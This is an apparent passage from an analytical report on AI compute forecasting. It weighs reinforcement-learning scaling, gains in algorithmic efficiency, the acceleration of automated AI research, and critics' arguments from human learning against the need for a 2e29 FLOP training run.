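Here R₀ is the share at the start, A is the ceiling, C is the compute spent, M is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model closely predicted the results up to 100,000 GPU-hours. Cheng and colleagues later found that the reliability of such predictions depends on the training data and the subject.

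Ord's 10,000-fold rule corresponds to a B of about 0.3 if the starting score is zero and the ceiling is 100 per cent. Doubling B would cut the requirement to 100-fold. Khatri and colleagues found that many changes to the training method raise B, which supports Epoch AI's reply. But they also found a ceiling, at 61 per cent for their best method on the 8-billion-parameter model. Better numerical precision in one part of the model had raised that ceiling from 52 per cent, and a larger model raised it further. More compute alone eventually stops helping, and the developer then needs a better method, new tasks or a larger pretrained model.

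Reinforcement learning can still be a good use of part of a large run. Suppose that Ord's figures are right and that gains from the two kinds of training simply add up. If pretraining compute grows by a factor P and reinforcement learning compute by a factor R, the improvement, measured in GPT generations, is

log₁₀(P)/2 + log₁₀(R)/6

A developer with a fixed budget would then do best to spend three-quarters of it on pretraining and a quarter on reinforcement learning. If compute for both grew 220-fold, the increase from GPT-6 Astra to a 2e29 FLOP run, pretraining would contribute 1.2 generations of progress and reinforcement learning 0.4. So even on Ord's pessimistic figures, reinforcement learning would add about a third to the gain from pretraining alone.

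### The cost of longer answers

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord tries to separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of longer reasoning. He compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with the model he assumes it was built on. The first column shows how much better the reasoning model did with answers of the same length, and the second shows how much it gained from reasoning for longer, with up to 30 times as many tokens.

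| Test | Gain at equal length, points | Gain from longer reasoning, points | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Developers pay for longer reasoning each time someone uses the model, so Ord expects further progress to make AI much more expensive to run. However, the shares come from a single early pair of models. Training also contributed to the gains in the second column, because it taught the model to use long reasoning well.

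Epoch AI answers that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly, so a task that needs expensive reasoning this year may be cheap before long. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that models use more tokens partly because people now give them bigger jobs. If a person charges $100 an hour, and a model first does an hour's worth of that work for $5 and later ten hours' worth for $50, the model's cost per job has risen tenfold but is still 5 per cent of the human cost. Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, although it illustrated the argument with invented data. A proper test would compare the growth in cost per task with the growth in time horizons.

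### Did the growth slow down?

In 2025 Epoch AI predicted that reinforcement learning would soon lose its main advantage, which was that its compute could grow much faster than total training compute. At a rate of tenfold every four months, it would catch up with the largest training runs by about 2026. After that it could grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year, and progress in reasoning might slow as well.

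The prediction about compute was right. A chart that xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that Grok 4 had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Epoch AI estimates that the whole run took 5e26 FLOP, so reinforcement learning would have taken about 2.5e26. GPT-6 Astra, 14 months later, took about 9e26 FLOP in total. Even if all of that had been reinforcement learning, it would be only 3.6 times Grok 4's amount, whereas growing tenfold every four months would have multiplied that amount by more than 3,000. Some developers that start from an existing pretrained model have used more reinforcement learning relative to pretraining. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, used more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than had been used to pretrain the base model.

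Progress has not slowed as Epoch AI thought it might, judging by the ECI and time horizons. Better training tasks may be part of the reason. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic discussed spending more than $1 billion in a year on environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks. According to SemiAnalysis, pretraining also improved because OpenAI fixed its earlier problems with it. If reinforcement learning had been an adequate replacement for pretraining, OpenAI would have had little reason to invest heavily in both for Astra.

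### What counts towards 2e29 FLOP?

Compute used for reinforcement learning counts towards a 2e29 FLOP training run, including the compute used to generate practice answers, because the model learns from those answers. A 2e29 FLOP run split evenly between pretraining and reinforcement learning would still confirm the forecast. Someone who expects progress to come from much more reinforcement learning is therefore disputing the importance of pretraining rather than the need for large training runs.

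The 2e29 FLOP forecast excludes compute used to answer users. If most future gains came from longer reasoning, AI could keep improving while training runs stayed far below that scale, and developers would have more reason to use their chips for customers. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* notes that the EU's AI Act imposes additional duties above 1e25 FLOP of training compute, a measure that also misses gains from longer reasoning.

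A training run with a large share of reinforcement learning would need more chips than a pretraining run that uses the same compute in the same time. Denain and Wu assume that chips reach 5 to 20 per cent of their peak speed in reinforcement learning, compared with 15 to 35 per cent in pretraining, because generating text one token at a time uses chips inefficiently. If utilisation in reinforcement learning is half that in pretraining, a nine-month run with its compute split evenly between the two would need 16.5 million H100-equivalents instead of 11 million.

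Reinforcement learning with 1e29 FLOP would also need far more tasks. A model with 4 trillion active parameters could generate and train on about 3,000 trillion tokens with that much compute. If each attempt took 100,000 tokens and the model made 16 attempts at each task, it would need about 2 billion tasks, more than 9,000 times as many as R1-Zero had. Repeating tasks would reduce the number needed, but Epoch AI warned in 2025 that developers might struggle to find or create enough varied problems. Tasks that take 10 million tokens per attempt would cut the number to about 20 million, but the model would then use a hundred times as much compute for each success or failure it learns from.

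## Can better algorithms and automated research replace compute?

Reinforcement learning is one of many improvements that have let developers reach a given level of performance with less compute. Algorithmic efficiency measures their combined effect: when it triples, a developer can match an existing model with a third of the training compute. Suppose it triples every year. The performance that a 2e29 FLOP run would deliver with the methods of December 2026 would then cost, four years later,

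2e29 / 3^4 ≈ 2.5e27 FLOP

That is less than three times the compute of GPT-6 Astra, and Colossus 2 could complete the training run in under a month. Reaching that performance would not require 11 million chips. The argument assumes that efficiency keeps improving even if developers stop building larger systems, and most of the dispute is about that assumption.

### How fast does algorithmic efficiency grow?

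The best-known estimate of algorithmic progress comes from Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, who in 2024 compared hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports that they found pretraining had become about 22,000 times as efficient, a gain of 2.8-fold a year. Developers with better methods also tended to train larger models, so some of the gains attributed to algorithms may have come from size. Parker Whitfill of MIT argued in 2025 that correcting for this could cut the estimated total gain about tenfold.

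*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses benchmark scores instead of prediction error. In simplified form, its formula is

score = k × log₁₀(compute) + b

Here k is the gain from each tenfold increase in compute, and b rises as methods improve. Any gain not attributed to compute is attributed to better methods, so the estimated gain from better methods depends heavily on k.

Estimates of growth in algorithmic efficiency depend heavily on how much a tenfold increase in training compute is assumed to raise a model's ECI score. The best score rises 14 points a year while training compute grows fivefold. If a tenfold increase adds 11 points, as it did between the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1, compute explains 7.7 of the 14 points, and the other 6.3 are equivalent to 3.7-fold annual growth in algorithmic efficiency. If it adds 15 points, as measured for Llama 2, efficiency grows only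 1.7-fold a year. If it adds 5, as between the two largest Llama 3.1 models, efficiency grows 126-fold a year, which is hard to believe. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some of the usual assumptions could change estimates by close to a factor of ten.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects newer figures. The compute needed to match GPT-2's prediction error fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Estimates that include reinforcement learning and other later training are higher. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates 3.5-fold a year using time horizon data, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.9 to 37. A 2026 estimate by Ho is tenfold a year. The last column of the table repeats the calculation above for each rate.

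| Estimate | What it covers | Growth a year | Cost of the same performance after four years, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 | pretraining to 2023 | 2.1-fold | 1e28 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | pretraining to 2023 | 2.8-fold | 3e27 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | all training | 3.5-fold | 1.3e27 |
| Ho, 2026 | all training | 10-fold | 2e25 |

Much of the improvement may come from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared improvements in model design, from GPT-2 to the open model OLMo 2, with improvements in training text. The older text was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. The newer text included UltraFineWeb, a set of pages that a trained classifier picked as useful from scrapes of the whole web. Taken at face value, the result implies that data engineering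 accounted for most of the progress between 2019 and 2024, though Patel and Han call that interpretation naive.

*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) points out that part of the measured efficiency comes from training models on the kind of work that benchmarks contain. Alibaba trained Qwen 3 on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, while Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on ordinary web pages. Llama 2 would probably answer questions about obscure forum posts from 2008 better, but no benchmark tests that. The compute saving is real for a customer who wants code, but it may be much smaller for work that nobody has good training data for.

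### Small models that beat large ones

Sara Hooker, a former head of Cohere's research lab, makes the best-known case against relying on scale. In *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025), she argues that the relationship between training compute and performance is highly uncertain and changing fast. She had already asked whether bigger is always better in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), which is about rules for models trained with more than a certain amount of compute.

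Hooker's examples are small models that outperform much larger ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B beats Falcon 180B, and Cohere's Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM 176B despite having only 4.5 per cent as many parameters. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* reports that she also plotted two years of submissions to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, and found the same trend.

These comparisons use parameters, which can be a poor guide to training compute. Falcon 180B trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, which took 3.8e24 FLOP by the formula 6ND. Llama 3 8B trained on 15 trillion tokens, which took 7.2e23 FLOP. It has 22 times fewer parameters than Falcon but used only about five times less compute. BLOOM trained on only 366 billion tokens and took 3.9e23 FLOP. A model with 8 billion parameters uses that much after 8 trillion tokens, so Aya 23 may not have taken much less compute to train than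 BLOOM, though it certainly takes less to run.

The small models in both pairs are also newer, so the comparisons show that the compute needed to match an old result falls quickly. To show that the frontier needs less compute, Hooker would have to compare models of different sizes made with the same methods and find that the larger ones were no better. But Llama 3.1 70B is clearly better than Meta's 8B version.

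GPT-5 supports her argument better, because it beat GPT-4.5 with less training compute. But OpenAI then scaled up the new methods for GPT-6 Astra.

### What a hundredth of the compute buys

Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, show how far a developer can get today with much less compute. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active, and Moonshot pretrained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, which comes to 3e24 FLOP. Even if further training has tripled that total for later versions such as K2.6, they would have used about a hundredth of the 9e26 FLOP for GPT-6 Astra.

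Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. At the recent pace of 14 ECI points a year, that lag equals about 8 points. At the estimated 5 to 11 points per tenfold increase in compute, a model trained with a hundredth of the compute should score 10 to 22 points lower. So Chinese developers seem to do a little better than expected from their compute, although these figures are rough and K2.6 may not be typical.

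Unlike leaders, followers can copy methods that others have already shown to work and train on answers from stronger models. A small lag at a hundredth of the compute therefore makes it harder for a company to earn back the cost of a huge run, as *Meek Models* also argued. It is weaker evidence that the whole industry could have advanced as fast on the followers' budgets.

### Better methods also make compute more valuable

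A developer whose methods become 81 times as efficient needs only 2.5e27 FLOP to match a result that used to take 2e29. If it still uses 2e29 FLOP, it can get a result that would have taken 1.6e31 with the old methods. Companies competing to have the best model have a strong reason to use the full 2e29. This fits Epoch AI's view that algorithms matter mainly because they let developers use more compute.

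The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, three of whom also wrote *Meek Models*, are the best evidence for this argument. To find which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold gain, they took a small Transformer, the type of network behind current language models, and removed improvements such as newer activation functions and optimisers one at a time. Most of the improvements had each saved less than half of the compute. Multiplying the individual gains gave a factor of 21.7 over an LSTM, the older type of network that Transformers replaced, but the measured combined gain was only 7.9. Adding published estimates for better data, tokenisers and mixture-of-experts designs still left the total below 100.

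The missing gains appeared when they varied the size of the models. They define the gain as a function f(C), such that the new method needs only C/f(C) to match what the old method achieves with compute C. For most inventions f was about the same at every size. For the change from LSTMs to Transformers it grew with size. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at a high level of error and 29 times as efficient at a lower one, which takes more compute to reach. Extrapolated to 1.3e22 FLOP, a typical budget for notable models in 2023, the gain was 352-fold. The Chinchilla rule, which corrected an earlier habit of using too little data for large models, added a factor of 3.7, and everything else a factor of 2.6:

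352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

Measured logarithmically, 88 per cent of this gain comes from the two changes that depend on scale. A developer who stayed at 1e16 FLOP would have gained perhaps 20-fold over the decade, less than the 32-fold gain from cheaper hardware under Moore's law.

This makes the measured yearly rate of algorithmic progress depend on which older model is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a modern mixture-of-experts model's advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63 per cent a year, without any new algorithms, just because compute budgets grow 4.1-fold. The same model's advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at a factor of two, so measured against that baseline there is no yearly progress. If developers stopped increasing compute, the advantage over the LSTM would stop growing too, and the calculation that turned 2e29 into 2.5e27 FLOP would no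 longer work.

Large training runs may also help companies discover better algorithms. An algorithm that improves results only at large scale can look useless in a small test, so a company with little compute might abandon it.

But this is a very long extrapolation from experiments whose largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, and small errors in the fitted curves could change the 352 a great deal. The researchers did not test data improvements themselves, and their account stops in 2023, before reasoning models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* has the same gap, because its main method assumes that improvements raise b without changing k. It is still unknown whether the newest improvements depend on scale as much as the Transformer did.

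### What would happen if compute grew more slowly?

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker turn the dependence on compute into a forecast. In their model, a time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A:

Y = F(A × C)

Efficiency in turn comes from experiments, which need compute E. After a short adjustment period,

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

where λ measures how much extra experiments help and β how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If training and experiments take fixed shares of a company's research compute, A and C both slow down when that compute does. Time horizons and compute grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, and from this Whitfill and colleagues derive that the two growth rates are proportional. Halving the growth of compute would halve the growth of time horizons.

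They checked one part of the model against the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose models vary in size but hardly in methods. Time horizons rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, though the rise flattened somewhat among the largest models. The estimated slope is 0.454, so ten times the compute with the same methods makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long. At that slope, the 220-fold increase in compute from GPT-6 Astra to 2e29 FLOP would make the time horizon about 12 times as long. That is roughly a year of progress at the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, close to the low end of the estimate from ECI scores.

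The forecast is based on OpenAI's spending projections from 2025, in which compute grows at about its previous pace until 2028 and then more slowly.

| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One-month tasks, 50 per cent success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80 per cent success | 7 years |
| One-week tasks, 50 per cent success | 2 years |
| One-week tasks, 50 per cent success, if returns to compute fall | 7 years |

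The model leaves out research labour, so within it AI researchers cannot make up for a shortage of chips. When Whitfill and colleagues added human staff as a check, halving compute growth cut the growth of time horizons by about 45 per cent instead of 50. But they assumed that OpenAI's staff would keep growing 1.6-fold a year, and a company that can copy its AI researchers could grow its workforce much faster.

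Recent progress has also been faster than the model predicts. *METR time horizons now 10x year* argues that progress sped up in 2024 and 2025 without faster growth in compute, because companies found new methods such as large-scale reinforcement learning. Time horizons that double every 3.6 months grow tenfold a year, whereas both time horizons and compute had previously grown three- to fourfold a year. If the two were strictly proportional, compute would have had to grow tenfold as well. Part of the speed-up may have come from more spending on research, since Anthropic's compute bill for training, research and internal use rose almost fivefold in a year, but that is still well short of tenfold. The delays in the table are best read as what would happen if methods did not change again.

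### Can AI researchers make up for a shortage of chips?

Automated research is the hardest version of the objection to answer, because it could speed up the search for better methods. Much depends on whether research labour and experimental compute are substitutes or complements. A company with a million AI researchers could run fewer experiments if more thinking can replace them, but if the researchers need experiments to make progress, a shortage of chips would leave most of them idle.

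According to Cunningham and colleagues, Whitfill and Wu tried in 2025 to work out how easily staff and chips can replace each other in AI research. They looked at how AI companies responded when the relative prices of the two changed, since a company that can easily replace one with the other should shift its spending towards whichever gets cheaper. The results were inconclusive because public data are poor and nobody outside the companies knows how much they spend on running AI models for research.

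Cunningham and colleagues avoid the question by measuring the whole loop, in which better AI makes research more productive and better research improves AI. They calculate that the loop would keep accelerating without growth in staff or compute only if each one-point rise in ECI made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimate from engineers' reports about coding agents that the actual figure has been around 9 per cent and rising.

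Below 15 per cent, AI still speeds up research, but the acceleration fades unless companies keep adding people or chips. On this estimate, automated research could not yet replace compute in September 2026. However, both percentages are rough, and the gap between them is small enough to close within a few model generations.

The loop could also stall after a promising start. Suppose that training has two necessary parts, each using half of the compute, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces that part's compute to zero, the total only halves. Improvements to low-level GPU programs are also limited, because a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where a computer can easily check the result, and less with designing new architectures. Yet a new architecture, the Transformer, produced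 most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured.

Choosing experiments well can also save compute. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* defines research taste as the judgment that guides a researcher when the way to find the right answer isn't obvious, and describes it as a multiplier on compute. A team that needs half as many experiments to reach a result can get twice as many results from the same chips. Most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to work other than final training runs, so the potential saving is large.

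AI models that are better than human researchers at choosing which experiments to run would weaken the assumption that only more chips can produce more algorithmic progress. But experiments whose results appear only at large scale would still need large amounts of compute.

### Has research already sped up?

The most direct evidence comes from METR staff who worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026, with access to internal benchmark scores, training data and about fifteen employees. They found that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up.

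If capability depends on compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and compute grows fivefold a year while efficiency grows threefold, the product grows 15-fold a year. Doubling that pace on a log scale means 225-fold growth, so if compute still grows fivefold, efficiency has to grow 45-fold. After two years at that rate, a capability that would have needed 2e29 FLOP would need about 1e26, less than Grok 4 used. It seems more likely that the scores overstate the change than that efficiency has jumped this much, but even a fraction of that jump would significantly reduce the compute needed.

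METR's estimate is very uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses of the scores gave speed-ups of 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's older scores were too low. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration but thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Employees said that AI mostly helps human researchers and rarely contributes entirely on its own.

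In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw no sign that a lack of chips, data or ideas would stop the acceleration in the next twelve months. This is the finding most relevant to the 2e29 forecast, but outsiders can't check it. According to the report, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the work.

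In the same month, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reached a different conclusion: it found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. The Russian article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) reports that AI wrote more than 75 per cent of the company's production code, but about 88 per cent of changes still needed human edits. It also reports that an index of 92 tests had risen by 0.118 points a month since April 2026, compared with 0.091 before, but the difference was not statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more investment and compute.

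The two companies' results are closer than they look, because Google DeepMind's index rose 30 per cent faster than before and METR said it would not be surprised if the true speed-up at Anthropic were also 1.3-fold. Google DeepMind's measurement also covers only a few months, which is too short to detect a modest change. By late November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was crediting the recent leap in its models to AI's help in building them (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). He gave no new measurements, so this is weaker evidence than the report.

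If automated research does accelerate AI progress, it could make a 2e29 FLOP run either less or more likely. Automated AI researchers need chips to run on and chips for their experiments, and neither use counts towards the size of a training run. If developers gain more from this research than from a larger final run, they will use their chips for the research. But if it makes each model much more profitable, they will have more money for large runs and better methods to use in them. Specialists at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind told the consultancy Gladstone AI in October 2026 that they expected full recursive self-improvement to begin within 3 to 12 months. If they are right, developers will find out which effect is stronger before spring 2028, when they have to commit the money for a 2e29 FLOP run.

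## Does human-level ability require a different way of learning instead of more scale?

The prominent AI researchers Ilya Sutskever, Richard Sutton, Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus all think that current models lack something that larger training runs will not supply. If they are right, a developer could finish a 2e29 FLOP run on time and still have a system that learns far less well than a person. They disagree about what is missing.

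### What the critics think is missing

In November 2025, a year after his talk about the limits of data, Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *Ilya Sutskever* that AI was returning to an age of research after an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. He said he did not believe another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. A 2e29 FLOP run would be about 400 times the size of the largest known run at the time, which used about 5e26 FLOP.

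Sutskever's main reason is that models generalise much worse than people. He compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks today's models resemble the first. He suspects that developers make this worse by choosing reinforcement learning tasks that look like the benchmarks they want to do well on. That would help explain why a model can pass very hard tests but introduce a second bug when asked to fix one, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second.

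Sutskever keeps most of his ideas for a remedy secret, but he does suggest wider use of value functions, which estimate partway through a task how well it is going. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong, whereas R1-Zero had to finish a whole answer before it could learn anything. But he expects value functions only to make reinforcement learning more efficient, and considers generalisation the more fundamental problem.

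Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, argues in Patel's *Richard Sutton* that language models learn what a person would say in a given situation, while an animal learns what happens after it acts. The animal can then check its predictions against the world and correct them. Sutton does not count predicting the next token as a goal, because it changes nothing in the world. Without a goal, he sees no basis for calling one answer better than another. Patel replied that models trained on mathematics problems do have a goal, and that they had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is more like planning with known rules, while a system has to learn the consequences of its actions from the world itself.

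This objection fits the models of 2023 better than those of 2026, because developers train the newer models heavily on the results of the models' own attempts. However, those attempts mostly take place in simulated settings with checkable tasks, whereas Sutton wants a system that keeps learning from everything that happens to it.

LeCun, who now chairs the start-up AMI Labs, thinks AI needs world models. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he defines a world model as a system that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action, and predicts the resulting state. Such a system can compare several actions before choosing one. He says almost none of today's AI agents can predict the outcome of their actions.

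Video shows more of the physical world than text does, but LeCun argues in French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* that predicting it pixel by pixel is hopeless because most of the detail is unpredictable. His alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts an abstract summary instead. One network, the encoder, turns a piece of video into a list of numbers. Another network predicts the list for the next piece, and training reduces the difference between the predicted list and the real one. The encoder can then leave out unpredictable details, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree.

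The difficulty is that the encoder could produce the same list for every video, which would make the predictions perfect and useless. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, prevent this with a second term:

loss = prediction error + λ × penalty

The penalty grows as the lists depart from a bell-shaped distribution, so it would be large if all the lists were the same, and λ sets its weight. Their model has only 15 million parameters and trains on one GPU in a few hours. It plans up to 48 times as fast as world models based on large pretrained networks, and gives competitive results on a range of simulated control tasks. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) describes a study which also found that learning to predict, rather than to reconstruct the image, makes a video model's internal representations useful for choosing actions. These results support LeCun's design for robots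 and planning, but they are little evidence of whether it could replace language models in other work.

Marcus has long argued that neural networks need to be combined with symbolic methods, which use explicit rules and variables as algebra and computer programs do. The rule "if X is Y's mother, then Y is X's child" works for any X and Y, but a network that learns from examples may pick up a fact in only one direction. Patel (2023), in *Will scaling work?*, describes a model that could name Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son. Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, pointed out that Grok 3 still made basic errors with 15 times the compute of Grok 2. He accepted that scaling may be part of the solution but thought AI would probably also need "genuinely new ideas".

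The success of coding agents partly supports him, because they combine a neural network with ordinary software that runs and checks the code the network writes. But developers kept enlarging the networks as they added these tools.

The critics also differ on timing. Sutskever expects a system that learns as well as a person, and then surpasses people, within 5 to 20 years, which could be as early as 2030. He thinks present methods will improve for a while and then "peter out", though the companies that use them may still earn enormous revenue. LeCun expects a longer wait. In April 2026 he said that, at the very best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path. Marcus thought in 2025 that general intelligence was increasingly unlikely in the near term. A forum post from November 2025, *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, puts the chance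 of general intelligence before the end of 2032 at less than 1 in 1,000.

### The argument from the human brain

People are evidence that a much better way of learning exists. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of estimating the computing speed that would be enough to do what the brain does. He concluded that 1e15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough, given the right software. Thirty years is about 9.5e8 seconds, so a person's first thirty years come to

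1e15 × 9.5e8 ≈ 1e24 FLOP

GPT-4's training took about 20 times as much compute as this estimate, and a 2e29 FLOP run would take about 200,000 times as much. If the estimate is even roughly right, human-level ability can be learned with far less than 2e29 FLOP.

The uncertainty is very large, as the table shows.

| Brain's speed, FLOP/s | Carlsmith's view | Thirty years, FLOP | Compared with 2e29 |
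|---|---|---|---|
| 1e13 | low end of the plausible range | 9.5e21 | 1/21,000,000 |
| 1e15 | more likely than not enough | 9.5e23 | 1/210,000 |
| 1e17 | high end of the plausible range | 9.5e25 | 1/2,100 |
| 1e21 | less than 10% chance that more is needed | 9.5e29 | 5 times as much |

Thirty years of brain activity would involve more computation than the forecast 2e29 FLOP training run only if the brain performed more than 2e20 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks this unlikely, but he calls his figures back-of-the-envelope calculations and says that neuroscientists have reached no consensus. Sutskever also concedes that neurons may do more computing than most people think. Besides speed, a computer would need enough memory and bandwidth to match the brain.

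The calculation does not show how to build such a learner, because nobody knows the brain's algorithm. GPT-6 Astra used more than 900 times as much compute as the central estimate for a human life. If compute were the only thing missing, developers would have matched human learning some time ago.

The comparison also leaves out evolution. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, stress that animals, unlike AI models, don't start from a random network. Each inherits a nervous system that shapes what it can learn and how fast. A fair comparison should therefore include at least part of the evolutionary search that produced that nervous system.

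Ajeya Cotra tried to do this in a 2020 forecast of transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. Epoch AI's summary lists six biological comparisons she used to estimate the training compute required with 2020 methods.

| Basis of the estimate | Central estimate, FLOP | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime, adjusted upwards | 1e28 | 5% |
| Network as powerful as the brain, feedback within minutes | 1e32 | 15% |
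| Network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 1e33 | 10% |
| Network as powerful as the brain, feedback within days | 3e34 | 30% |
| Network as powerful as the brain, feedback after weeks to years | 1e37 | 20% |
| All computing by nervous systems during evolution | 1e41 | 10% |

She assigned the remaining 10 per cent probability to all these figures being too low. Her lifetime figure is 1e28 rather than 1e24 because she multiplied by about a thousand to account for what evolution had already built in, then raised it further because human designs are usually less efficient than natural ones.

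Only the lifetime figure is below 2e29, but better algorithms reduce all the estimates. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, it improves by a factor of 3^10, or about 59,000, between 2020 and 2030. That would bring the 1e32 and 1e33 estimates well below 2e29 and the 3e34 estimate close to it. Cotra assumed a doubling every two to three years, which gives a factor of only 10 to 32 by 2030 and leaves every estimate except the lifetime figure above 2e29. The biological comparisons therefore cannot show whether 2e29 FLOP is far too little or more than enough.

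Sutskever has a good reply to the point about evolution. Evolution may explain why people see and move so well, since their ancestors needed those skills for hundreds of millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and programming from far fewer examples than models need, and nobody's ancestors did either until very recently. He infers that people have a better general method of learning, not just a large store of inherited knowledge. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte of data, which fits this view. However, evolution may well have produced that method too, and its search could have required an enormous amount of computation.

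### Learning from less, and learning on the job

Data efficiency is how much a learner gains from a given amount of experience. The forum post illustrates the gap between people and AI with AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II after 60,000 years of simulated play. Even a professional who had played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have only 23 years of total playing time, so people learn the game more than 2,500 times as fast. The comparison ignores what a person already knows about maps, armies and money, but that knowledge is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

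An invented sceptic in Patel's *Will scaling work?* estimates that the models of 2023 were trained on text equal to 20,000 years of human language input. By that count, a 20-year-old has learned from a thousandth as much. The gains in data efficiency published so far are small by comparison, and even the fivefold gain that Kim and colleagues estimated would leave a 200-fold gap.

LeCun instead counts the data in bytes. He says the internet's public text comes to about 1e14 bytes, roughly as much as reaches a child's visual cortex in four years. If bytes are the right measure, children don't learn especially efficiently, and developers should train on video. But children born blind also learn to speak and reason, so most of that visual data can't be essential.

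The robot experiment in *V-JEPA 2* (2025) suggests that a system can learn quickly if it has already learned a great deal. The paper pretrained a JEPA model on more than a million hours of video, then trained it on only 62 hours of robot recordings. The model could then plan how to grasp and move objects in places it had never seen, as long as someone gave it intermediate goals. The video amounts to more than 114 years, so pretraining may do for such a model some of what evolution did for animals.

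Continual learning means that a model keeps learning after release, while it works, without losing earlier skills. Dupoux and colleagues write that AI models learn "essentially *nothing*" once deployed. Teams of experts choose the data and training methods, and they must retrain the model if the world changes.

Developers cannot simply leave training switched on, because new lessons tend to overwrite old ones. Suppose a very small model makes its predictions with the formula

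prediction = a × x + b × y

Suppose a model that computes ax + by has learned that x = 1 and y = 1 should give 2, with a and b both equal to 1. It then trains on a new fact, that x = 1 and y = 0 should give 3. Only a affects that answer, so training raises a to 3 and leaves b at 1, and the old inputs now give 4. Setting a to 3 and b to −1 would fit both facts, but training on the new fact alone never changes b. Developers can avoid the problem by mixing old data with the new, but that takes more compute.

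A deployed model can also keep notes and earlier conversations in its context, the text it reads before it answers. Patel argued in the Sutton interview that models already adapt in this way, for instance when they notice that an approach to a problem is failing and try another. Sutton replied that a real continual learner would store what it learns in its parameters. He said the world is too large for developers to teach a model everything in advance, including how a particular company works and what its clients like.

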